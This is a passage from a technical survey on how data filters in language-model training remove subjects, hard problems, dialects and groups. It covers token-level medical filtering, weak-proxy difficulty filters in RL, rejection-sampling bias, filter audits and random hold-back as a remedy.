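None of these experiments measured what a target model fails to learn when a classifier removes nearly all of one subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford deliberately filtered out medicine, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, to test whether filtering could keep such knowledge out of a model. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while leaving related subjects such as biology intact.

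Researchers labeled medical tokens in a sample of documents using features inside a 9-billion-parameter language model that respond to medical content. They then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, built on a 224-million-parameter model, and ran it over FineWeb-Edu. The target models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With loss masking, the target model still received the medical tokens as context but did not train on predicting them, as in Rho-1. With removal, a placeholder also replaced each medical token.

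Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. They estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical articles. With token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model had used more than 7,000 times as much computation as that estimate. If computation grows with the square of model size, the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. Filtering whole documents gave only about a 30-fold slowdown.

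The slowdown grew with model size. Loss on medical text still fell as filtered models became larger, but more slowly than for unfiltered ones. Suppose the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−α) and the filtered loss to C^(−β), where C is computation and β is smaller than α. If the two curves start from the same point, the slowdown is

C^(1 − β/α).

If β were half of α, a hundred times more computation would multiply the slowdown by ten.

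The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not noticeably change in other subjects. Document filtering was less precise. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those marked were medical.

The filtered models could still learn to refuse health questions. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

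This differs from the results with toxicity filters, where less toxic training data made models worse at recognising toxic text. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse medical questions by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which does not work for toxic text because it often consists of familiar words. In support of this explanation, small filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as unfiltered models, but token filtering made them much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

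### Weak labels and random errors

Rathi and Radford also trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on labels from a weaker, 13-million-parameter model. The classifier became more accurate than the smaller model when the labels were for individual tokens, but was consistently less accurate when they were for whole documents.

In another test, the classifier learned from sentence or document labels, so every token in a sentence or document had the same label. Filtering with this classifier was only slightly less effective. A token classifier can therefore correct some of its teacher's errors, but none of these tests used a teacher that could not recognise a whole branch of medicine.

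Random errors did more harm to the filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the best classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. The slowdown was also about ten times smaller when filtering began only after 40% of training.

### From deliberate to accidental removal

The largest target model was eight times the size of the classifier's underlying model, yet it could not learn from the remaining text what the classifier had removed. Developers therefore cannot rely on a stronger target model to make up for text that a filter wrongly removes. If a small proxy model mistakenly rejected nearly all the text on some subject, larger target models would probably fall further behind in that subject, and tests of other subjects would not reveal the loss.

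The share of text removed may also be a poor guide to the damage. The medical classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1, a measure that combines missed tokens and false alarms. If the two errors were about equally common, the classifier left roughly a tenth of the medical tokens in the data. If these had been a random tenth, training on ten times as much text would have made up for the loss. That would take 10 times the computation, or 100 times if the model grew in proportion, both far less than 7,000 times.

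The model therefore seems to have learned very little from the surviving tokens. Some were probably not medical, since the labels contained mistakes, and others had lost their context because placeholders had replaced the surrounding words. The flipped labels damaged the filter more, perhaps because they let through a random sample of medical tokens, including the most informative ones. A proxy model that consistently rejects the most informative text in a subject could thus do more harm than one that rejects a larger share of that subject's text at random.

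The 7,000 figure does not apply to Rho-1 or to ordinary quality filters. Rathi and Radford built a classifier to catch as much text on one subject as possible and applied it from the start of training. Rho-1 selects tokens by excess loss rather than subject, keeps more than half of them in each batch, and changes its selection during training. Lin and colleagues also applied Rho-1 to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining on unfiltered text.

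Rho-1's token selection may still weaken models in ways that its published tests would miss. Lin and colleagues found that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during mathematical training. They saw no harmful effects, but they evaluated those models only on mathematics and science. A direct test would use a much stronger model to find tokens that are predictable but have low excess loss, such as a step in a difficult proof. Researchers could then compare the target model's loss on those tokens after training with and without selection.

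## Choosing post-training tasks by weak-model success

After pretraining a language model on text, developers usually train it further on tasks, a stage called post-training. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, a program called a verifier compares the model's answer with a known correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In rejection sampling, developers collect attempts, discard those the verifier marks wrong, and fine-tune a model on the rest.

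Before reinforcement learning, developers often drop problems that a model always or never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many teams keep only problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time. Rejection sampling favours easy problems even without such a rule, because a problem that the model never solves provides no correct answers to train on.

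### Why a group of failures gives no signal

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

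If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is 85% when p is 2% and 1.7% when p is 40%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed for at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 50 when p is 2% and about 3 when p is 40%.

When every attempt in a group fails, that set of attempts contains no contrast, but the problem may still be useful, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. Some methods can learn even from such a group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every success an advantage of 1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other results in the group. It proves that groups of failures then push the model, on average, towards solving the problem at least once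 in G attempts.

### When the failures belong to another model

Suppose a proxy model solves a problem 2% of the time. It fails all eight attempts with probability 0.98⁸ = 0.85, so a filter that drops unsolved problems will usually remove this one. If the target model would solve it 40% of the time, eight attempts by the target would include both successes and failures 98% of the time. The argument that unsolved problems provide no training signal depends on the target's success rate, but the filter measured the proxy's.

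Giving the proxy more attempts helps only slowly. It still fails the example problem on all 16 attempts 72% of the time and on all 64 attempts 27% of the time. Requiring more than one success excludes the problem even more often. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report on a medical model, prioritizes problems that the model in training answers correctly two to six times out of eight. The example problem would meet that criterion 88% of the time if the target attempted it, but only 1% of the time if the proxy did.

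Filtering by a weak model's success can distort the mix of subjects. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of geometry and algebra problems, and the target succeeds on 40% of its attempts in both. If the proxy succeeds on 2% of its attempts in geometry and 20% in algebra, a filter that requires at least one success in eight attempts keeps 15% of the geometry problems and 83% of the algebra problems. Geometry then falls from half of the pool to 15% of the training set, although the target could have learned equally well from either subject.

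*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how a problem's difficulty depends on the model. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model and tested several models on the problems selected during its training. A 7-billion-parameter model solved those problems more often than the smaller model had before training, but less often than the smaller model did afterwards. A success rate measured only once therefore goes out of date, even if it was measured on the model being trained.

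### Filters in recent technical reports

Many developers measure success with a smaller or earlier model. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a target built on GLM-4.5-Air, but its developers graded the difficulty of 21,200 mathematics problems by how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved them in eight attempts. For *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), developers used five attempts by a version of the target from before reinforcement learning. They selected 8,000 medium-difficulty problems for reasoning training from a pool of 200,000 tasks, though they also filtered for quality and balanced the subjects.

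*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a weak model's successes to identify easy problems and a strong model's failures to identify problems that might be faulty. The table compares this filter with two described earlier in less detail.

| Source | Models and attempts | Problems dropped | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
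| *Magistral* | Mistral Large 2, 16 attempts; then a 24B model after reinforcement learning, 16 attempts | Never solved or too easy; suspected wrong reference answers | 92% of 501,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 30B Qwen3 model, 16 attempts each | Solved at least 15 times by the 7B model; never solved by the 30B model; solved more often by the 7B model | 56% of 209,600, including stricter rules for mathematics and science |
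| *Closing the Data Loop* | Qwen3-8B, 4 attempts; then a stronger model, 5 attempts | Solved by the 8B model; then unsolved by the stronger model | 44% of the 815,300 left by the 8B model |

Using the weak model only to remove easy problems is safer, because a problem that a weak model solves reliably is probably easy for a stronger one too. But some of Cheng and colleagues' other rules could remove useful problems. For example, they suspected a wrong reference answer whenever the weak model succeeded more often than the strong one. If both models solve a problem with a correct reference answer 40% of the time, the weak model will come out ahead by chance in about 43% of comparisons.

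In science, where they trusted the verifier less, the strong model's success rate also had to be at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's. A problem with true success rates of 2% for the weak model and 40% for the strong model would fail that test about three times in four. The difficulty filter removed 89% of the science problems but only 24% of the programming problems.

### Saved computation and faulty problems

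Difficulty filters can make training much more efficient. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards barely improved when it trained on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems. Its rewards improved significantly when the set included only problems that the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts before training.

Bae and colleagues filtered problems during training by the target's current success rate, and matched the best validation result of unfiltered GRPO in less than half as many training steps. Keeping problems with a success rate between 20% and 80% raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 26.3 to 29.8. Filtering before training with the same limits gave 28.4 using the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model and 26.3 using those of the untrained target. The 7-billion-parameter model was larger than the target, so this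 comparison did not test a weak proxy.

Filters also remove faulty problems that can teach a model wrong answers. Suppose 5% of the problems in a pool have wrong reference answers that no model matches, and another 10% are sound but the proxy solves them only 2% of the time. If the proxy solves the rest easily, it will fail all eight attempts on 5 faulty problems and about 8.5 sound ones per hundred in the pool. A stronger model that solves the hard problems 40% of the time would fail all eight attempts on the same 5 faulty problems but on fewer than 0.2 sound ones. Repeated failure is therefore much better evidence of a fault when the model is strong.

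Selecting harder problems can also lower a model's performance on other kinds of tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems before and after difficulty filtering. Filtering raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1.

### Restoring the hard problems

*GLM-4.5* (2025) tested training on problems that a filter would normally drop, using a smaller experimental model. Training began with problems of moderate difficulty, then switched to problems with no successes in eight attempts but at least one in 512. The model's score on AIME 2024 kept rising, while a model that continued with moderate problems stopped improving. The second stage used only problems with verified answers, which reduced the risk of training on faulty ones.

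A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail all eight attempts but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 512. But finding such problems with 512 attempts takes 64 times as many samples as making eight.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) also checks whether a model can solve problems labeled "never solved". The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 counting problems, 20 of which the model had failed on all eight initial attempts. With 192 attempts per problem, the same model solved 95 of the 100 at least once, including at least 15 of those 20.

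Chaudhry then trained the model with GRPO on either all 100 problems or only the 73 that had produced both successes and failures. Average accuracy was 78.8% with all 100 problems and 77.8% with the 73, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On hard test problems, accuracy was 58.0% with all 100 and 52.7% with the 73. This drop is consistent with some of the discarded problems being useful, but the test included only 100 hard problems.

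Two other studies found benefits from training on hard problems. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used GRPO to train models on the 10% of examples that the models failed most often. This produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3 to 15% for easy examples. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that removing a step that replayed hard, undertrained problems lowered a model's score on AIME 2025 from 50.9 to 48.4.

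Some developers now make their filters reversible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removed problems that the model always or never solved in each pass through the data, but gave each unsolved problem a 10% chance of returning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removed only problems that an earlier version of the model always solved, gradually moved to harder ones, and measured success again when progress stalled. None of these experiments isolates the harm from a weak proxy. A direct test would filter one pool twice, once with a weak model's success rates and once with the target's own, and train a copy of the target on each result.

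### How rejection sampling favours easy questions

If a developer samples M answers to every question and keeps the correct ones, a question with success rate p contributes about Mp answers. With 100 samples per question, a question with a 90% success rate contributes about 90 answers and one with a 2% success rate contributes about 2. As an unintended result, the easy question has about 45 times as much weight in training.

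*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. MetaMathQA's creators sampled new answers to questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept the correct ones. The highest difficulty level had the most questions in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the new answers, and 51.1% of its questions had no new answers.

Tong and colleagues tried two remedies, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate the answers. The first was to keep sampling until each question had 40 correct answers. If the model's success rate on a question is p, this takes 40/p attempts on average, which is 44 attempts at a 90% success rate and 2,000 at 2%. This remedy has much the same effect as inverse probability weighting, but it adds new answers instead of giving more weight to a few old ones. The second was to collect more answers for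 harder questions, up to 192 each. Tong and colleagues limited the number of attempts in both cases, so some questions ended up with fewer answers than intended.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. All three training sets had about 590,000 examples.

| Target model | Ordinary rejection sampling | Equal quotas | More answers for hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
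| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Equal quotas raised Llama3-8B's score on MATH from 39.7 to 45.3, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose only from 81.7 to 82.5. The two models that were already better at mathematics also gained little. Tong and colleagues suggest that those models had little left to learn from these questions, so new questions would help more than new answers.

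Ensuring one correct answer for every hard question did not help much on MATH, so hard questions seem to need many correct answers each. Collecting them took about 150 million samples and 160 days on one A100 chip, though developers can reuse the data for many models.

Quotas per question, like the class quotas in image pruning, do not balance what is inside each group. If the weak model nearly always solves a question by one method, most of the 40 answers will use that method. The verifier also usually checks only the final result, so it accepts lucky answers, and these make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard questions. If 1% of attempts are right by luck, they make up about 1% of the correct answers to a question the model properly solves 90% of the time, but a third of those to a question it properly solves 2% of the time.

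The bias towards easy questions persists in more recent work. In Chaudhry's study, hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training problems but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept. Models trained on the kept answers scored 23.3 to 29.7% on hard test problems, compared with 29.0% before training and 40.7 to 58.0% after GRPO. GRPO also learns from failures and keeps sampling from the improving model, so the bias towards easy questions may explain only part of the gap. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of answers per problem but did not test this. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which introduces a set of computer-use tasks, discarded about half of a strong model's attempts as failures and did not rebalance the rest.

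Yandex's engineers had no reference answers for most of their mathematics problems, so they kept a problem only if at least half of the sampled answers agreed, and trained on the solutions that reached the agreed answer. This rule would drop a problem that the model solves 40% of the time if its wrong answers vary, and keep one on which it usually makes the same mistake. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that filtering by agreement helped and that the exact threshold made little difference. But in a related experiment, training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on difficult mathematics tests.

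## Audits of what filters remove

Tong and colleagues could measure the bias in rejection sampling because every answer belonged to a question of known difficulty. An auditor who wants to know which kinds of web text a filter removes must first label a sample of pages and then compare those the filter kept with those it discarded.

### How to run an audit

The auditor draws a random sample from the unfiltered candidate pool and labels each document for the behaviour of interest, without using the filter's score or a closely related model. After labelling, the auditor runs the filter and compares retention rates.

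Suppose a developer samples 20,000 documents and the filter keeps 6,000 of them, or 30%. In 200 of the 20,000, the writer notices a mistake and corrects it, and the filter keeps 24 of these. The retention rate for this behaviour is 12%, with a 95% interval of about

0.12 ± 1.96 √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200),

or 7.5% to 16.5%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap. The behaviour falls from 1% of the pool to 0.4% of the retained data. The interval would be wider if many of the 200 documents came from one website, because a single feature of the site's template could decide the fate of them all.

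Auditing rare behaviours takes very large samples, so auditors often label the documents with a classifier, and even small error rates can then distort the result. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the documents with self-corrections and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the same sample of 20,000 documents, 200 of which contain self-corrections, it flags 180 real cases and 990 false ones. If the filter treats the false cases like ordinary documents, the flagged group's retention rate is 27%. The audit misses most of the bias because most of the flagged documents contain no self-correction.

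When a pipeline has several stages, an audit of the whole pipeline cannot show which stage removed the missing data. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for web data, therefore reports the mix of topics before and after its hand-written rules and again after its model-based filter.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves as labels. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl and extracted topics, occupations and locations from the sites' "about" pages. They ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site, so the labels did not come from the text being filtered.

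One of the ten filters was a set of hand-written rules from Gopher, DeepMind's language model. The rules limit features such as length, repetition and symbols, and require a few common English words. The table shows the groups that lost the largest and smallest shares of their pages.

| Grouping | Most removed | Least removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Women's fashion, 47% | Law, 19% |
| Occupation | Jewellery designers, 42% | Counsellors, 16% |
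| Region | Eastern Asia, 31% | Northern Europe, 26% |

Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from heavily filtered topics and found lists of product names and specifications, probably from pages that had relied on pictures. Such lists contain few ordinary sentences, so they can easily fail rules about common words. Filters can therefore remove fashion pages even though none of the rules is about fashion.

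Five of the other filters used a model to score quality. For these, the researchers checked which pages scored in the top and bottom tenth. If a filter's scores did not depend on topic, 10% of each topic's pages would fall in each group.

| Text the model learned from | Topic with most pages in top tenth | Topic with most pages in bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News, 27% | Homes, 21% |
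| Pages linked from Reddit | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia (classifier) | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
| Wikipedia (perplexity) | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

Both the choice of trusted text and the type of model affected the ranking. The two filters based on Wikipedia alone had a rank correlation of only 0.38 across topics, while the perplexity filter had a correlation of 0.86 with a program that detects English.

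Differences between occupations were larger. The first classifier in the table, a copy of the one used for GPT-3, put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. The researchers compared 780 social roles, so chance would produce some outliers, but each role had at least 1,000 websites, and chance would seldom move a role's share in either tenth more than three percentage points from 10%.

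The last four filters were programs that identify English. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained foreign names that led the program to misclassify them. Topic explains part of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial products. After the researchers controlled for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four programs. The true losses may be larger, because every page in the study had already passed a loose test for English.

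### Which schools' newspapers score higher

Websites differ in both their writers and their kinds of text, so comparing them mixes the two effects. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reduced this problem by studying only school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools and scored them with a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier. For 968 of the schools, they compared each school's average score with data on the school and its area.

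Larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held fixed, the average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. These effects are small individually but add up. Compared with a school in an entirely rural county, the regression predicts a score about 12 points higher for a school in an entirely urban county that has four times as many students, local home values four times as high, and a share of adults with degrees 40 points higher.

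Together, the factors in the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects on individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Each doubling of an article's length added 9 points, so this classifier favoured long documents, whereas the OpenOrca classifier favoured short ones.

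### Dialects and languages

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. They labeled documents with a classifier trained on Twitter posts.

Their counts cover versions of C4 with and without a word list that removes pages containing offensive terms. Comparing the two shows that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American Language. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", as in "he running", were the most frequent feature of the dialect before filtering and much less common afterwards.

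The labelled documents made up 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered with an educational-quality classifier. If the sample is representative, the classifier kept these documents at about 3% of the average rate.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web documents labelled as African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to African American Language. Two of the other three had used Wikipedia as trusted text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in formal English.

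The labels are a serious weakness. Three native speakers checked a sample of labelled C4 documents. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier had given a 50 to 60% probability, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. The test of 16 filters used only documents above 80%, where the labels had been least reliable in C4. Those documents were also about a third shorter than the ones in White Mainstream English. The audit is therefore good evidence that filters remove text this classifier selects, but weaker evidence that they remove the dialect itself.

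A second test avoided the classifier by using hip-hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of interviews with speakers of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the transcripts over the lyrics and tweets. The test had no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it could not measure how differently the filters treat the two dialects.

Comparing languages is even harder, because the web pages available in each language may differ in quality. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) addresses this by scoring artificial encyclopaedia text as well as web pages. It reports that an English educational classifier, once adapted to many languages, gave consistent scores across them. It also compares the classifier with three large language models as judges, including on languages the classifier had not been trained on. Their agreement is encouraging,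 though the judges could share the classifier's errors.

### Mentions of women and men

Filters for harmful text and filters for quality can have opposite effects on the same group. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified people named in Common Crawl pages and looked up their gender and origin. The table shows the share of mentions that four of their seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and certain minorities in Western countries.

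| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first two filters removed proportionally more mentions of women, but they removed little text overall. The last filter removed far more text and raised women's share of all mentions from 21% to 25%. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, so some of the difference comes from the filters working as intended.

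*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined mentions of gender and origin in sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One of the filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not removal rates for the whole pool.

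The omission can reverse a comparison. Suppose a pool has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 20 sentences about the first group and 100 about the second, and the word list flags 15 of the 20 and 50 of the 100. The word list then accounts for a larger share of the flagged sentences about the first group (75% against 50%), but it flags a larger share of all sentences about the second (5% against 1.5%).

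Two annotators also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, though they disagreed with each other on 15% of decisions. The filters seem to remove a lot of acceptable text, but the rate for all flagged text could be quite different because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### Captioned images and groups that were already rare

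Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited the CLIP filter used to build DataComp, a large collection of images with captions. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest image-caption similarity. Captions with terms such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with most other identity terms. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often.

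Filtering removed a larger share of images from some groups that were already rare in the pool. The researchers ran face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied the 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Among people over 20, images of women were rarer than images of men of the same age and passed the filter less often. Among children and teenagers, images of boys were rarer and passed less often.

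The filter also favored English captions, which made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed 48% of the time. The overall pass rate was 30%, which implies that about 20% of other captions passed and that English rose to about 57% of the retained data. CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so it may have been unable to judge captions in other languages.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, but it did not hold for every group. When they grouped faces by race, images in the white group were by far the most common, but images in the Black and Latino groups passed the filter more often. Images in the Asian group passed least often.

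The racial labels came from CLIP's representation of each face, so the filter and the audit relied on the same model. If CLIP represented some faces poorly, it might both score their captions inaccurately and assign the faces to the wrong group. The gender results are more reliable because separate software produced a similar gap. Hong and colleagues do not claim that a person's identity caused an image to fail. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

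### Reasoning styles

Developers also filter the worked solutions they use to teach models to reason. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) audited a method that keeps the solutions that a model gives the highest average log probability per token. Four models generated 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored them. The selected solutions had much longer steps than the rejected ones.

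The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in several directions from there. If its log probability is f, the average for the other tokens is g, and each step has L tokens, the overall average is

g + (f − g)/L.

With f = −6 and g = −0.4, a solution with 8-token steps scores −1.1 and one with 60-token steps scores −0.49. The second ranks higher even though its tokens are no more predictable at the same position in a step. The method therefore tends to remove short steps, such as a quick objection or change of direction.

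The researchers estimated how much the share of first tokens affected the score and subtracted that effect. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the new selection scored 31.7% on AIME 2024, up from 16.7% with the original method, and 80.0% on a set of 500 competition problems, up from 59.4%. The original method had also drawn too heavily on one of the four source models, so a better mixture of sources may explain part of the gain.

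Selecting solutions by total length also changes the style of reasoning in the training data. *Select2Reason* (2025) reports that long solutions contain more reflection and backtracking, and that training on the shortest ones may make a model worse. A filter that favours short solutions could remove much of that reflection and backtracking even if every solution it keeps is correct.

### Whether unequal removal is a fault

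Some kinds of text may deserve to be removed more often. Comparing a filter's scores with another standard of quality is one way to check. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's classifier gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Its scores for 12,100 English-test essays correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, it gave higher scores to non-fiction than to poetry and plays. The classifier did not measure accuracy or literary merit, but text can lack both and still be useful for training.

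Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, divided web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on different selections of pages. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Sampling pages in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filter's selection, without using its scores to choose individual pages, preserved up to 84% of that gain. Most of the filter's benefit on these tests therefore came from favouring some topics and formats over others, which would appear in an audit as unequal removal.

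The filter's proportions of topics and formats could still be improved. Wettig and colleagues calculated a mixture to suit two of the nine tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, and applied the filter separately within each topic and format. The average score rose to 56.2%. The filter's unequal removal had helped on average, but using the filter alone had lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. The new mixture raised it to 62.5%. The best mixture for HellaSwag included more tutorials and more pages about hobbies and fashion.

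Results differed for the DCLM filter, which selects text resembling chatbot conversations. Copying its mix of topics and formats without using its scores performed considerably worse, so the filter seems to have picked better pages within each category.

### From removed text to lost behaviour

A low retention rate does not prove that a model will lose an ability. If a filter keeps 12% of the documents showing a behaviour, 120,000 remain out of a million, which may be plenty, but only six remain out of 50. A model may also learn the behaviour from other text. But the remaining documents may be poor examples of it, as the medical tokens that Rathi and Radford's filter missed seem to have been.

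None of the studies of "about" pages, school newspapers, African American Language, mentions of people and captioned images involved training models on the filtered data, so evidence about model behaviour has to come from training runs, such as those by Wettig and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' experiments with reasoning steps, and the earlier work on toxic and medical text. After an audit, a developer could restore a random sample of the removed documents, train a second model on the same number of tokens, and test both models for the behaviour of interest. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how large a difference chance could produce.

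*No Filter* (Pouget et al., 2024) makes a similar comparison for models that match images with text. Many developers keep only pairs with English captions, so the study trained models with and without this filter. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO, two standard image benchmarks, but worse on images from poorer households and on tests of cultural knowledge. Judged only by the standard benchmarks, the filter would have looked like an improvement. Training on all languages first and then on English pairs improved cultural knowledge without lowering scores on the standard benchmarks.

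## Methods for correcting the bias

Training on all languages before narrowing to English captions, as in *No Filter*, helped because the researchers already suspected what the English filter was removing. With random hold-back, the developer doesn't need to suspect what a filter removes. They keep a small random share of the pool regardless of score, so every kind of text has some chance of reaching the target model.

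### Random hold-back

Before any filter runs, the developer draws a random number for every document and uses it to mark, say, 1% of them. Marked documents enter the training set even if the filter rejects them. The developer also stores every draw and score. Documents above the filter's threshold have a retention probability of 1 and those below it have a probability of 0.01, so overlap holds and the weights are known. The draw affects retention but is unrelated to a document's value, so it can also serve as an instrument.

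Random sampling has to come before the first stage of the pipeline. Reflection's pipeline removed most of its text before the classifier ran, so randomly sampling what remained would reveal nothing about the removed text.

If the filter keeps 10% of the pool, a lottery that admits 1% of the rejected documents adds another 0.9% of the pool, so about 8% of the training set is rejected text. A 0.1% lottery would lower that to about 0.9%. Mohri's experiments suggest that large models can tolerate such text. Adding web pages with their words in random order to a pool of 670 million tokens made a model with 15 million parameters worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless they were eight times the size of the pool. However, those models made many passes over a small pool. In a single pass over plentiful data, each lottery document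 replaces one that the filter preferred.

Hold-back, which keeps a random sample of the documents a filter rejects, works least well for rare text. If only 50 documents show some behaviour and the filter rejects them all, a 1% sample will probably include one or none.

A randomised threshold is a more gradual version of the same idea. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a filter that kept a document with score s if a random draw from a Pareto distribution was greater than 1 − s. The code in the paper implies a retention probability of

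π(s) = (2 − s)^(−α), with α = 9.

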